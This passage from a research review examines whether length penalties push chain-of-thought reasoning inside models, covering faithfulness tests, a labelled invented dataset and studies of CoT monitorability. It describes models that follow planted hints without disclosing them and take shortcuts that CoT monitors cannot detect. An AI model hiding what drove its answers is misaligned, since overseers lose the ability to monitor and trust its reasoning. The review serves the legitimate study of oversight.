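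Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, adapted both tests to vectors. They used models that reason in six latent steps, replaced one step at a time with zeros, and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed in 10 to 20 per cent of cases or more for several models, while on common-sense questions the rate mostly stayed below 10 per cent. When they stopped the models early, the common-sense answers were usually available after a few steps, but the maths answers kept improving, in several cases up to the sixth. This contrast resembles the one between recall and multi-step problems in written reasoning. The early-stopping figures are somewhat inflated, though, because they count a question as solved from the first step that gives the right answer, even if a later step gives a wrong one, so lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions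 accumulate.

A more serious problem is that a model that no longer writes its steps may not be doing them. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tracked a GPT-2 model as training replaced its written steps with latent ones. The model had to follow a chain of links described in sentences and say which of two items the chain led to. For 405 questions, they changed one link to make the other item correct, then checked whether the model changed its answer.

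As the model went from two latent steps to three, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8 to 90.6 per cent. Over the same ten passes through the data, the share of its right answers that changed correctly after the edit fell from 69.5 to 28.3 per cent. Editing alone didn't explain the errors, because by the end of training the model got 97 per cent right when an edit left the answer unchanged, but only 21 per cent when an edit changed it. The model had probably found a shortcut that worked on the original questions, although anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the search had moved inside the model.

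The same check is worth running on any model used to validate a measure. In the theatre problem, changing the number of broken seats from 129 to 139 should change the answer from 1,674 to 1,614. Nine-digit multiplication is a good choice partly because it is hard to see what shortcut could produce the right digits.

Jin and colleagues also replaced the latent steps with random noise at successive checkpoints. As training went on, the noise changed fewer answers in a version of GSM8K with two answer options, but more answers when the model had to produce the number itself. The training method and the problems were the same, so the answer format alone can reverse the apparent trend. This is another reason to prefer questions with open numerical answers.

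### Forcing the reasoning into the text

A good measure should also shift the other way when more of the reasoning has to pass through the text. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this without any training. Their model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, split each question into subquestions and answered each in a fresh conversation, without seeing the original question. To decide whether one band formed before another, for example, it would answer a separate subquestion about each band's founding year. In a final call, the model answered the original question from the list of results. In a milder version, the model wrote the subquestions and their answers in one continuous text.

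The table gives averages over four multiple-choice tests, with 300 questions from each. Truncation sensitivity is the area over the curve on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | Truncation sensitivity | Answers changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples but no reasoning | 79.7 | – | – |
| Ordinary CoT | 86.0 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6 | 11.7 | 28.7 |
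| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8 | 20.5 | 33.6 |

Answering the subquestions separately made the model's answers roughly twice as sensitive to truncation of the written reasoning and more than three times as sensitive to errors in it. The model's weights were the same, so its ability to reason without writing out the steps can't have changed. As an investigator would want, both measures therefore respond to how a model reaches its answer as well as to what it could do without written reasoning.

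Putting the subquestions in one text tripled the effect of errors but hardly changed the effect of truncation. Perhaps a wrong answer to a clearly stated subquestion is just easier to carry forward than a wrong remark in a paragraph. Style alone could cause a similar effect in a comparison between a wordy checkpoint and a terse one.

The text can also omit something that shaped the answer even when sensitivity to errors is high. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21 points with ordinary CoT, 29 with subquestions answered in one text and 9 with subquestions answered separately, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention the suggestion. The single-text version had the largest drop despite being three times as sensitive to errors as ordinary CoT.

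### Larger models and easier sums

Before these purpose-built models existed, Lanham and colleagues used model size as a rough substitute, expecting more capable models to need their CoT less. On six of their eight tests, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a CoT more often than both the smaller models and the largest one. The smaller models gained little accuracy from a CoT, so they probably couldn't make much use of it.

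To control difficulty, the experiment used addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a CoT, and models of any given size did so more often on easier sums. We would expect this if models could do more of the adding internally when they were larger or the sums were easier.

Later work only partly confirms these 2023 results. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the experiments on three families of open models. Larger Llama 2 models changed their answers less often on the multiple-choice tests. On addition, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 relied most on its CoT for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, whereas the earlier results suggested that the model size that relies most on CoT should depend on the problem's difficulty. The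 test compared only three sizes, so it could easily have missed a difference.

Bentham and colleagues also found that some weak models looked independent of their CoT because they kept choosing the same letter. To correct for this, they divided the rate of unchanged answers by how often a model chose the same letter after the options were shuffled. The corrected score was strongly correlated with accuracy (R² = 0.74), and they question whether it measures anything else. Part of the correlation probably comes from the correction itself, because an accurate model has to choose a new letter when the right option moves, which makes the divisor small.

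Accuracy also affects the uncorrected measure. A model that is right 96 per cent of the time both with and without a CoT must give the same answer at least 92 per cent of the time, however it reasons. If a length penalty or its control raises accuracy in both conditions, answers will change less often for that reason alone.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) extends the size comparison to reasoning models. Larger models depended less on the final part of their reasoning and were more robust to truncation and errors. The paper suggests that larger models either reason better without writing it down or have memorised the answers. Running the same comparison on newly written problems would help distinguish these explanations.

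## Combining the measures into a verdict: a worked example

A rise in no-CoT accuracy, a lower truncation curve and more silent recovery can each have a cause other than migration. The case for migration is much stronger when all three change together in a pattern that those other causes wouldn't produce.

No single measure is enough for a verdict, because the measures respond to different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve the others, and recommends interpreting them together. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) measured how well several tests agreed with labels for individual CoTs, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. On a set of logic questions, early answering scored between −15 and 13 for four models, and inserted errors scored between 6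 and 30. The labels record whether a CoT was faithful, which isn't quite the same as whether a step moved inside the model. Still, the scores are too low to justify classifying a single CoT from one of these tests, though averages over hundreds of questions can be informative.

### What each kind of shortening predicts

The table gives the change to expect in a penalised model, compared with the no-penalty control at the same point in training.

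| How the text got shorter | Accuracy with CoT | No-CoT accuracy | Truncation area, in steps | Silent recovery | Accuracy lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops repetition | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Writes the same steps more tersely | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same, or higher if the notation is private |
| Does a step internally | Same | Higher or same | Lower | Higher | Same |
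| Loses a step | Lower | Same | Lower | Same | Same |

Migration leaves no-CoT accuracy unchanged if the model could always do the step without writing it out. The truncation area falls both when a step migrates and when it is lost, because a model that skips a step reaches its final answer sooner, even if that answer is wrong. Accuracy with a CoT distinguishes the two cases.

Liu and colleagues made a similar table for their deliberately faulty models and never combined the scores into one number. Some signals appeared earlier than others. On one task, the rewording score was most informative at early checkpoints and then weakened, so they could have missed that signal if they had tested only the last checkpoint.

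### An invented data set

Suppose an investigator trains an open reasoning model with the standardised length reward at α = 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and saves each run after 50, 100 and 200 rounds. The starting model writes 1,000 tokens per question and answers 82 per cent correctly with a CoT and 30 per cent without one. Before training, the investigator picks α = 0.4 at round 100 as the main comparison.

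Both accuracies come from 1,000 separately written word problems with numerical answers. The truncation and rewording tests use 500 of these, chosen at random. For truncation, the investigator keeps one solution per question fixed and resamples only the answer, as in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026). The error test uses 500 questions that every checkpoint nearly always solves. The investigator changes one calculation in each control solution, and every checkpoint continues freely from the same altered solutions.

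The figures in the next table are invented. Length is a percentage of the starting model's. Standard errors are in parentheses, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends.

| α | Round | Length | Accuracy with CoT, % | No-CoT accuracy, % | Truncation area, steps | Silent recovery, % | Lost to rewording, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | 82 (1.2) | 31 (1.5) | 3.0 (0.1) | 8 (1.2) | 2 (1.3) |
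| 0 | 100 | 82 | 83 (1.2) | 33 (1.5) | 2.9 (0.1) | 9 (1.3) | 2 (1.3) |
| 0 | 200 | 75 | 84 (1.2) | 35 (1.5) | 2.9 (0.1) | 10 (1.3) | 3 (1.3) |
| 0.1 | 50 | 80 | 82 (1.2) | 32 (1.5) | 3.0 (0.1) | 9 (1.3) | 2 (1.3) |
| 0.1 | 100 | 65 | 83 (1.2) | 35 (1.5) | 2.8 (0.1) | 11 (1.4) | 3 (1.3) |
| 0.1 | 200 | 52 | 84 (1.2) | 41 (1.6) | 2.8 (0.1) | 11 (1.4) | 3 (1.3) |
| 0.4 | 50 | 60 | 82 (1.2) | 34 (1.5) | 2.9 (0.1) | 11 (1.4) | 3 (1.3) |
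| 0.4 | 100 | 42 | 82 (1.2) | 42 (1.6) | 2.3 (0.1) | 22 (1.9) | 3 (1.3) |
| 0.4 | 200 | 30 | 81 (1.2) | 47 (1.6) | 1.8 (0.1) | 33 (2.1) | 4 (1.3) |

The tests need checking before anyone reads the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) borrows a routine from laboratory measurement that includes a null test, in which two samples from the same model should show no difference. Here the investigator runs every test twice on the control at round 100, and no pair of results differs by more than 1.3 standard errors.

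*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that, on some problems, a transformer without the content of its chain can't exceed a fixed accuracy once the input is too long for its depth, however it was trained. The investigator therefore also adds 100 puzzles that no checkpoint should be able to solve without writing out its reasoning. Each involves following a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps. Without a CoT, every checkpoint stays near the guessing rate of 20 per cent. If a penalised checkpoint had scored 60 per cent, it would probably have been writing out its reasoning somewhere.

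### Reading the numbers

The first measure to check is accuracy with a CoT. If it had fallen sharply, as it did in the flat-penalty run by Xie and colleagues, lost steps would be the main explanation and the other measures would be hard to interpret. Here accuracy holds except at α = 0.4 after 200 rounds, where the model scores 81 per cent and the control scores 84.

The investigator then subtracts the control's score at the same round from each penalised score. Each column heading gives the largest standard error in that column.

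| α | Round | Accuracy with CoT (1.1) | No-CoT accuracy (1.4) | Truncation area (0.1) | Silent recovery (2.1) | Lost to rewording (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0 | +1 | 0.0 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | +2 | −0.1 | +2 | +1 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0 | +6 | −0.1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 0 | +3 | −0.1 | +3 | +1 |
| 0.4 | 100 | −1 | +9 | −0.6 | +13 | +1 |
| 0.4 | 200 | −3 | +12 | −1.1 | +23 | +1 |

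Because all the models answered the same questions, the standard errors follow Miller's formula for paired scores:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. For no-CoT accuracy in the main comparison, with r = 0.6, this is √(1.6² + 1.5² − 2 × 0.6 × 1.6 × 1.5) = 1.4 points. The 9-point rise is more than six standard errors. The 3-point rise at α = 0.4 after 50 rounds is just over two, and with 30 differences in the table, one or two that size could appear by chance.

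If the penalty is the cause, a stronger penalty or longer training should usually have a larger effect. No-CoT accuracy does rise with both. Silent recovery barely changes at α = 0.1 but rises sharply at 0.4. The penalty could still be the cause, because an effect can stay hidden until the penalty is strong enough. Kaplan, for example, fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. With reasoning on, they looked normal until the share reached 90 per cent.

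The jump might also depend on how short the CoT has become, regardless of the penalty's strength. The two checkpoints with CoTs at 60 and 52 per cent of the original length were trained with different penalties, and neither shows a clear change in silent recovery. Continuing the α = 0.1 run until its CoTs reach 42 per cent would show whether the penalty's strength matters separately from CoT length.

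In the main comparison the measures agree. Accuracy held steady, no-CoT accuracy and silent recovery rose, the truncation area fell, and rewording did no extra damage, which is the pattern expected when a step is done internally. The swap test supports this. When both models answer from the control's partial text, the penalised model leads by 81 per cent to 79. When both answer from the penalised model's text, it leads by 79 to 66, so its advantage grows by 11 points, with a standard error of at most 2.7. Retraining both models with a new random seed gives differences of 7 points in no-CoT accuracy and 16 in silent recovery, so the result doesn't depend on a single seed.

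The investigator next examines individual solutions to estimate how much reasoning moved inside the model. Of the penalised model's 820 correct solutions, 197 (24 per cent) lack at least one intermediate result, compared with 4 per cent of the control's. The investigator then asks both models for just the missing numbers, with no working allowed.

| Who can supply the missing numbers | Solutions | Likely explanation |
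|---|---|---|
| Both models | 110 | The model could always do the step and stopped writing it |
| Only the penalised model | 58 | The model learned to do the step internally |
| Neither model | 29 | Private notation, memory, or a format the model handles badly |

Steps therefore seem to have moved inside the model in 168 solutions, or about one in six after subtracting the control's 4 per cent. The model could already do most of these steps.

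Migration accounts for very little of the shortening. The penalised model writes 420 tokens per question, 400 fewer than the control's 820. If each affected solution lacks two results of about 40 tokens each, migration saved 0.20 × 2 × 40 = 16 tokens per question, or 4 per cent of the reduction. The rest was mostly padding or wordiness. This is plausible because *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41 to 52 per cent of reasoning tokens come after a model first reaches its final answer, and *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the thinking in correct solutions comes after the answer has settled.

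At α = 0.4 after 200 rounds, the same signs are stronger, but the model has lost 3 points of accuracy. It misses 75 questions that the control answers correctly, and correctly answers 45 that the control misses. When the investigator tells it to write out every step, it recovers 20 of the net loss of 30 questions. So this checkpoint does more steps internally and also skips some that it needs.

### More ability without more use

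The measures conflict at α = 0.1 after 200 rounds. No-CoT accuracy is 6 points above the control's, a gap of more than four standard errors, but silent recovery and the truncation area have barely changed.

The truncation area has to fall somewhat here, because the first point on a truncation curve is the model's answer with no reasoning. Suppose most of the newly solved questions used to need about two written steps. If 6 per cent of questions each lose two steps, the average falls by 0.12, which matches the observed 0.1. The fall in area is therefore no evidence of anything beyond the rise in no-CoT accuracy.

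The investigator next looks at the 125 questions that this model answers without a CoT and the control doesn't. When the model is free to write, it still writes out every intermediate result for 118 of them. The error test includes 62 of the 125. After reading a wrong number, the model follows it in 41 of those 62, or 66 per cent, about the same rate as on the other questions. In those 41 cases, the model used the text even though it could have worked out the right answer without it.

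In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the model has less need to think out loud but is just as inclined to. For now, a reader can learn as much from its CoTs as before. But the model no longer has to write those steps, so further training could remove them without lowering accuracy, and the penalty favors removing them. This checkpoint should count as an early warning, not as a case of migration.

The investigator should report an upper bound with the finding of "no change in use". Silent recovery rose by 1 point with a standard error of 1.6, so the true rise could be as large as 4 points, and a small amount of migration could still be there.

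### False alarms and false reassurances

Each of these results suggests that reasoning has moved inside the model when it may not have.

| False alarm | What may have happened | Sign that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT accuracy jumps | The model writes its working in the answer | Many tokens before the answer, or success on questions that need a CoT |
| No-CoT accuracy rises modestly | The model has got used to short answers | The lead disappears with solved examples or light fine-tuning |
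| Silent recovery is high | The questions are easy | The control recovers just as often |
| The CoT predicts the model's answers less well | The answers have become less consistent | Ten answers to the same question vary more than before |
| Other models can't follow the text | The model writes in private abbreviations | A plain rewrite that adds nothing restores their accuracy |

Jia and Mu classed 94.5 per cent of Gemma 2's continuations on GSM8K as silent recoveries, even with no length penalty. In most of the settings where faithfulness fell, the inconsistency that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found explained more than half of the drop.

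The opposite mistake is to take one of these results as evidence that nothing has moved.

| False reassurance | What may have happened | Sign that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT accuracy is flat | The model stopped writing steps it could always do | Intermediate results are missing from correct solutions |
| The relative truncation score rises | The model dropped padding after settling on its answer | The area in steps is flat or lower |
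| Cutting the text ruins accuracy | The cut broke the answer format | Accuracy falls below the no-CoT score |
| The model follows every inserted error | The errors are only in steps it still writes, or it copies the last number | It recovers silently from errors in the control's fuller text |
| Overall accuracy holds | Gains on some questions hide losses on others | Counts of questions gained and lost, and scores on other tasks |

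In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), cutting the reasoning short lowered a system's accuracy from 78.1 to 32.6 per cent, probably because the cut stopped the model from finishing the required answer format. The model scored higher, at 44.7 per cent, when it answered without any supporting documents, so the drop is not good evidence that it depended strongly on the reasoning text.

Copying is common too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that putting a wrong value at the end of the reasoning did more damage than removing the end, because models often copied the value. As for accuracy, the post *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes a length-penalised model that kept its score on competition maths but fell from 94 to 84 per cent on counting spelling mistakes, partly because it had started checking whole paragraphs at a time.

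### What an outsider needs to check the verdict

A developer could run all these tests and still publish only "no-CoT accuracy rose by 9 points", which an outsider couldn't assess. A report that someone else can check needs at least the following:

- The exact reward, including any division by the group's standard deviation, with the penalty strengths, rounds and random seeds, and the same details for the no-penalty control.
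- The source of the questions, how the investigator selected them, and any overlap with the training data. If several questions are versions of one problem, the report should count the problems as well. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test three times too small.
- The prompts, answer prefix and token limits for each test, and how often the model wrote reasoning when it wasn't supposed to.
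- The scoring rules, including the full prompt for any language model used as a judge and its agreement with people. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that the measured faithfulness of the same kind of output depends heavily on the classifier.
- Every score for every checkpoint, with paired differences from the control, their standard errors, and a note of which comparison the investigator chose beforehand.
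- The null test, and a test on a model known to reason internally. The second has to confirm the direction of the change as well as its size. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), one measure of whether a model needs its CoT separated two models clearly but ranked them the wrong way round.
- The smallest change the tests could have detected, wherever the report claims there was none.
- The results for each question and a random sample of full CoTs, including some with missing steps.

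If the developer can publish only part of this, the question-level results matter most, because an outsider can use them to recalculate the differences and standard errors and look for missing steps without access to the model.

### What a developer can do during training

The response that gives up the least is to stop training earlier or apply less pressure to shorten the CoTs. In the invented data, switching from α = 0.4 at round 100 to α = 0.1 at round 200 would leave the CoTs at 52 per cent of their original length instead of 42, with no clear sign that the model relies on them less. The model would use an extra 100 tokens per question. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* says a measured decline in monitorability should be a warning to rely on it less, so a developer that keeps the shorter model also needs to depend less on reading its CoTs.

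A developer may be able to see the padding running out before the other measures change. Wang and colleagues tracked the correlation between answer length and correctness during training with a length penalty. The correlation was negative at first, meaning longer answers were more often wrong, but it weakened as training went on. A developer could reduce the penalty as the correlation approaches zero, though nobody seems to have tested whether migration begins around that point.

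Training can also avoid penalising text that the model may need. Li and colleagues wait until the model has mastered a question, then penalise only answers longer than a "safe length" based on the model's own correct solutions. They also stop compression early and then train for accuracy again. This should limit lost steps, but it less obviously protects against reasoning moving inside the model.

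A more direct remedy is to reward the model for CoTs that its output depends on. Bakker and Anwar sample several CoTs z and outputs o for each prompt x, then give each pair the reward

r = (1/|o|) · [ln p(o | x, z) − ln(average of p(o | x, z′) over all the sampled CoTs z′)]

where |o| is the output's length in tokens. If the model would produce the same output whichever CoT it read, the reward is about zero, so a CoT that leaves out what the model does internally should earn little. They used this on GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of compression. On GPQA-Diamond it recovered 56 per cent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 per cent of the token savings. On AIME it recovered only 24 per cent and kept 73.

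Their monitorability score comes from a language model that judges whether the text is complete and readable, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model's answer again depends on the steps that had been missing. The developer would have to repeat the truncation, error and swap tests on the repaired model, and at least one of them should be unlike anything in the training reward. *LIFT* (2025), for example, trains models on one kind of change to their reasoning and keeps truncation as a separate check.

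## What published length-penalty experiments have found

Most published length-penalty experiments report how much less the model wrote and how accurate it stayed. Fewer check whether a reader can still tell from the shorter text what drove the answer. Hardly any measure accuracy without a chain of thought, with the chain cut off at different points, or with errors inserted into it, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether reasoning has moved inside the model.

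### When accuracy falls along with length

The clearest case of lost steps is Xie and colleagues' flat-penalty run on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The model's average answer on GSM8K shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. The average reward, calculated as accuracy minus 0.005 per token, still rose from 0.15 to 0.21.

A version of this model trained to answer directly got 21 per cent right, so writing out the reasoning added about 33 points. The penalised model kept 15 of those points, or 44 per cent, while writing 38 per cent as many tokens. The gain from reasoning therefore shrank almost in proportion to the length of the text. If the model had learned to do most of the missing steps internally, it would have kept more of its accuracy. Xie and colleagues report only accuracy and length for this run, so the model could still have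 done a few of the missing steps internally and skipped many others.

Other models have lost far less accuracy. At α = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model in Arora and Zanette went from about 4,000 tokens to 2,600 on MATH-500 and lost 2.2 points. At α = 0.2, it wrote 83 per cent less than the starting model on GSM8K and 27 per cent less on AIME 2024, where it lost 4 points, or 12 correct answers out of 300.

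Some of the text the model dropped was plainly padding, and its loss can be explained without hidden computation. When asked for 1 + 1, the starting model wrote more than a page. It reached 2 within a few sentences, then went on to consider fingers, binary numbers, Python, the Peano axioms and Roman numerals. After training at α = 0.4, the model's reasoning was three sentences long.

The amount of padding in the models' answers before training seems to explain the contrast better than model size, since Arora and Zanette's 1.5-billion-parameter model also got much shorter with little loss of accuracy. The Llama model began with 78 tokens per problem, which is barely enough to state the steps, so a cut of more than 60 per cent had to remove some of them. The reasoning models began with hundreds or thousands of tokens. The rewards also differed, because a short wrong answer can score higher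 than a long correct one under the flat penalty but not under Arora and Zanette's reward.

The strongest results of this kind come from work on the training method. *DLER* (2025), from Nvidia, uses one of the simplest penalties, cutting answers off at a length limit. It reports outputs over 70 per cent shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier shortening methods, and attributes those methods' accuracy losses to poor reinforcement learning rather than crude penalties. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) reports CoTs 47.3 per cent shorter and accuracy 1.48 per cent higher across five maths and science benchmarks.

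Neither result shows whether the missing reasoning moved inside the model, because both papers rely on accuracy and length as evidence. Models settle on an answer early, so much of a 70 per cent cut in length could be padding.

### How far the shortening can go

Accuracy eventually falls as the chain of thought gets shorter. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* describes a capacity threshold, a length below which a model's accuracy collapses. It also found that length penalties shortened the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model less than those of a 7-billion-parameter one. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* reports that very aggressive shortening removes reasoning before the model has learned to do without it. Training on problems that were too simple made chain-of-thought length collapse quickly.

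When Arora and Zanette added back the division by the standard deviation, which they normally leave out, length fell fast and accuracy fell sharply with it.

A collapse shows that the model couldn't do the deleted steps internally, at least not yet. The threshold should therefore be lower for a model that can do more in its forward passes, and it should fall during training if reasoning is moving inside the model. An investigator could check this by holding length just below the threshold and continuing to reward accuracy. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* proposes a similar method to stabilise training, which is to switch off the penalty near the threshold and train for accuracy under a fixed maximum length.

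If accuracy then recovers at the same length, the model has either become better at choosing what to write or learned to do more of the reasoning without writing it down. This seems to be one of the more likely places to find reasoning that has moved inside the model. The no-CoT and swap tests would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody seems to have run them in this setting.

### A no-penalty run with a hidden penalty

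Arora and Zanette found that answers got shorter even when they trained with no length penalty. They first attributed this to their starting models or to easy training problems. In a later version of the paper, they traced it to the training software, which divided each answer's loss by its length.

With that division, each token in a short correct answer gets a bigger update than each token in a long one, so training favours short correct answers even at α = 0. When Arora and Zanette removed the division, answer length no longer changed in the zero-penalty run. Their original control was therefore already under some pressure to shorten its answers, so comparing a penalised checkpoint with it would understate the full effect of rewarding brevity.

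Anyone running a no-penalty control should check for this before training. Shortening in somebody else's control run, such as the one Wang and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B, may also come from the details of the loss rather than being a natural effect of reinforcement learning.

### The text that disappears

Arora and Zanette also found that some kinds of reasoning became rarer as α rose. The average number of checks per answer fell from 4.6 to 1.2, instances of backtracking (abandoning an approach) from 19.1 to 6.4, and explorations of alternatives from 26.3 to 2.1.

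The counts fell by 74, 67 and 92 per cent. Shorter text contains less of everything, so the falls alone mean little, but their unequal sizes show that the mix changed too. Exploration of alternatives fell by a larger percentage than backtracking.

A brevity reward would probably remove the model's written checks first, because an answer that goes straight to the solution is both short and correct. Most of these checks may be unnecessary on easy problems, but on hard ones some of the lost checks would have caught mistakes. Arora and Zanette didn't insert errors into the reasoning, so we can't tell from their counts whether the model still checks its work internally or has stopped checking.

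Some of the change is in which method the model uses by default. After training with a length penalty, a Qwen3-4B model looked for spelling mistakes a paragraph at a time instead of checking every word. It went back to checking every word when the prompt told it to think step by step, so it could still use the old method.

One coding task required the model to turn a method of a class into a separate function and return the complete program. A heavily compressed Qwen3-4B wrote the new function correctly but often stopped before copying out the rest of the class. Its performance recovered fully when researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed editing, which showed that the model had been skipping only text it could have copied unchanged.

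A language model that read the CoTs couldn't detect this shortcut in advance, because the CoTs never discussed it. That limits what a monitor can catch, but it isn't good evidence that reasoning moved inside the model. The length penalty gave the model a new reason to leave things out, and there is no sign that it used to write out a decision about whether to copy the remaining code.

### Testing disclosure with planted hints

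*Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect CoTs to become less monitorable over time. Investigators usually test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the investigators check whether the CoT mentions that influence. The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers whose CoT mentions it.

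On this test, Arora and Zanette's starting model scored 0.622, and the model trained at α = 0.1 scored about 0.5. An ordinary model that hadn't been trained to reason at length scored 0.301. The length penalty seemed to make the CoT disclose less about the hint, though still more than the ordinary model's CoT did.

In early 2026, two researchers rescored the same family of checkpoints and found the opposite. They also applied Arora and Zanette's reward to Qwen3-4B and to Nemotron-Nano-8B, an open model from Nvidia. On about 5,000 MMLU questions with several kinds of hint, disclosure rose as the penalty got stronger and as training went on. The rise was roughly proportional to how much the model's CoTs had shortened on MATH-500, a separate set of maths problems.

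Other results are mixed. The mid-2026 paper *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* reports that a monitor's detection rate on Qwen3-14B fell from 69 to 49 per cent, with a no-penalty run as the control. In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect of length penalties on a monitor after controlling for the model's accuracy. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how well a CoT predicts answers to related questions and found harm in only some settings.

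### Why the direction depends on the test

Changing only the scoring rule can reverse the result. Arora and Zanette searched the CoT for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention counted as disclosure. The 2026 repeat had a language model judge whether the CoT used the hint as a reason for the answer. If the tested model wrote that the professor favours C but that it should think for itself, and then chose C, its CoT counted as disclosure under the first rule but not the second.

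These invented counts show how both results can hold for one pair of models. Each case covers 100 answers that switched to the hint.

| What the CoT does with the hint | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it as a reason for the answer | 20 | 35 |
| Mentions it, then claims to set it aside | 42 | 15 |
| Never mentions it | 38 | 50 |

Disclosure of the hint falls from 62 to 50 per cent if every mention counts, but rises from 20 to 35 per cent if only admitted reliance counts. A length penalty could plausibly produce this pattern, because mentioning the hint and then dismissing it uses tokens without helping the model reach its answer.

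When the two researchers went back to counting mentions, their figures matched Arora and Zanette's within the margin of error on every checkpoint but one. So this part of the dispute is mostly about what to count. Which count is better depends on its purpose. Counting admitted reliance comes closer to measuring whether the CoT gives an honest account of how the model reached its answer. For a monitor, even a dismissive mention is useful, because it shows that the hint was there and the model noticed it.

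This may also help reconcile the 2026 repeat with the fall in detection on Qwen3-14B. A monitor can detect a mention even if the CoT includes no admission of reliance, so the detection rate might follow the mention count, which fell. That is only a guess until someone scores the same CoTs for mentions, admitted reliance and monitor detection. Qwen3-14B is also much larger than the models in the repeat.

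The disclosure rate also differed considerably depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the two researchers had to try different positions to match the earlier figures. For their main results they put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers. Moving the hint changes which answers switch, and therefore which CoTs are included in the calculation.

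Some of those switches happen by chance, because the model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers out of 1,000 and the CoT discloses the hint in 60 of them, while another 30 answers switch to the hinted option by chance. The measured disclosure rate is 60/130, or 46 per cent. If length pressure makes the model less consistent and chance switches double to 60, the rate falls to 60/160, or 38 per cent, even though the CoT still discloses the hint in 60 of the 100 answers it changed. Asking each question several times without the hint would show how many chance switches to expect.

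Third, the studies accounted for length differently. In the 2026 repeat, the model disclosed the hint most often in CoTs within a certain range of lengths, even before training. A penalty could therefore raise disclosure just by moving more CoTs into that range. To test this, the two researchers applied the starting model's disclosure rate at each length to the penalised model's mix of lengths.

Suppose the starting model discloses the hint in 60 per cent of short CoTs and 30 per cent of long ones, and 40 per cent of its CoTs are short. Its overall disclosure rate is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42 per cent. If training raises the share of short CoTs to 80 per cent, that change alone would raise the overall rate to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 per cent. If the penalised model's rate is 71 per cent, the change in length could account for 12 points of the 29-point rise, but not the other 17 points, or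 59 per cent of it. The example is invented, but its 59 per cent matches the share the researchers found for their most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B checkpoint.

Length alone therefore doesn't account for the rise, and the researchers have no good explanation for the rest. But CoTs of equal length aren't equivalent in the two models, since a 500-token CoT may be the starting model's response to an easy question and the penalised model's response to a hard one. A stricter control would compare the two models on the same questions as well as at the same length.

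MacDermott and colleagues controlled for accuracy, which addresses a separate problem. A model that has lost steps may write confused reasoning, which a monitor may find harder to interpret whether or not the model is deliberately omitting anything. Comparing against a run without the penalty doesn't remove this effect, because the penalty itself may have reduced accuracy.

After each switched answer, the two researchers also asked the model directly whether the hint had been a significant input. They then asked again with the question reversed, because models tend to favour yes or no. Where the CoT had mentioned the hint, penalised models reported its influence more often. This held when they were given the starting model's CoT in place of their own, so the difference didn't come only from the text they were reading.

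None of these results measure whether reasoning has moved inside the model. Before any length penalty, the starting model failed to mention the hint in about 38 per cent of Arora and Zanette's switched answers. A hint's influence also isn't a calculation that the model used to write out step by step, so a model could become more or less open about hints whether or not it still writes out its arithmetic. The hint studies report no truncation or error-injection results for these checkpoints, and they measure accuracy only after the model has had a chance to reason.

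### Safety changes that accuracy doesn't show

Shortening chain-of-thought can also change behaviour that a maths benchmark doesn't cover. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared models whose chain-of-thought had been shortened in several ways with the original models. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, whether it admitted that the text provided didn't answer a question, and how accurately it answered exam questions in 29 languages.

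On Qwen3-8B, the largest safety loss came from the exact-length version of L1, which uses reinforcement learning to control length.

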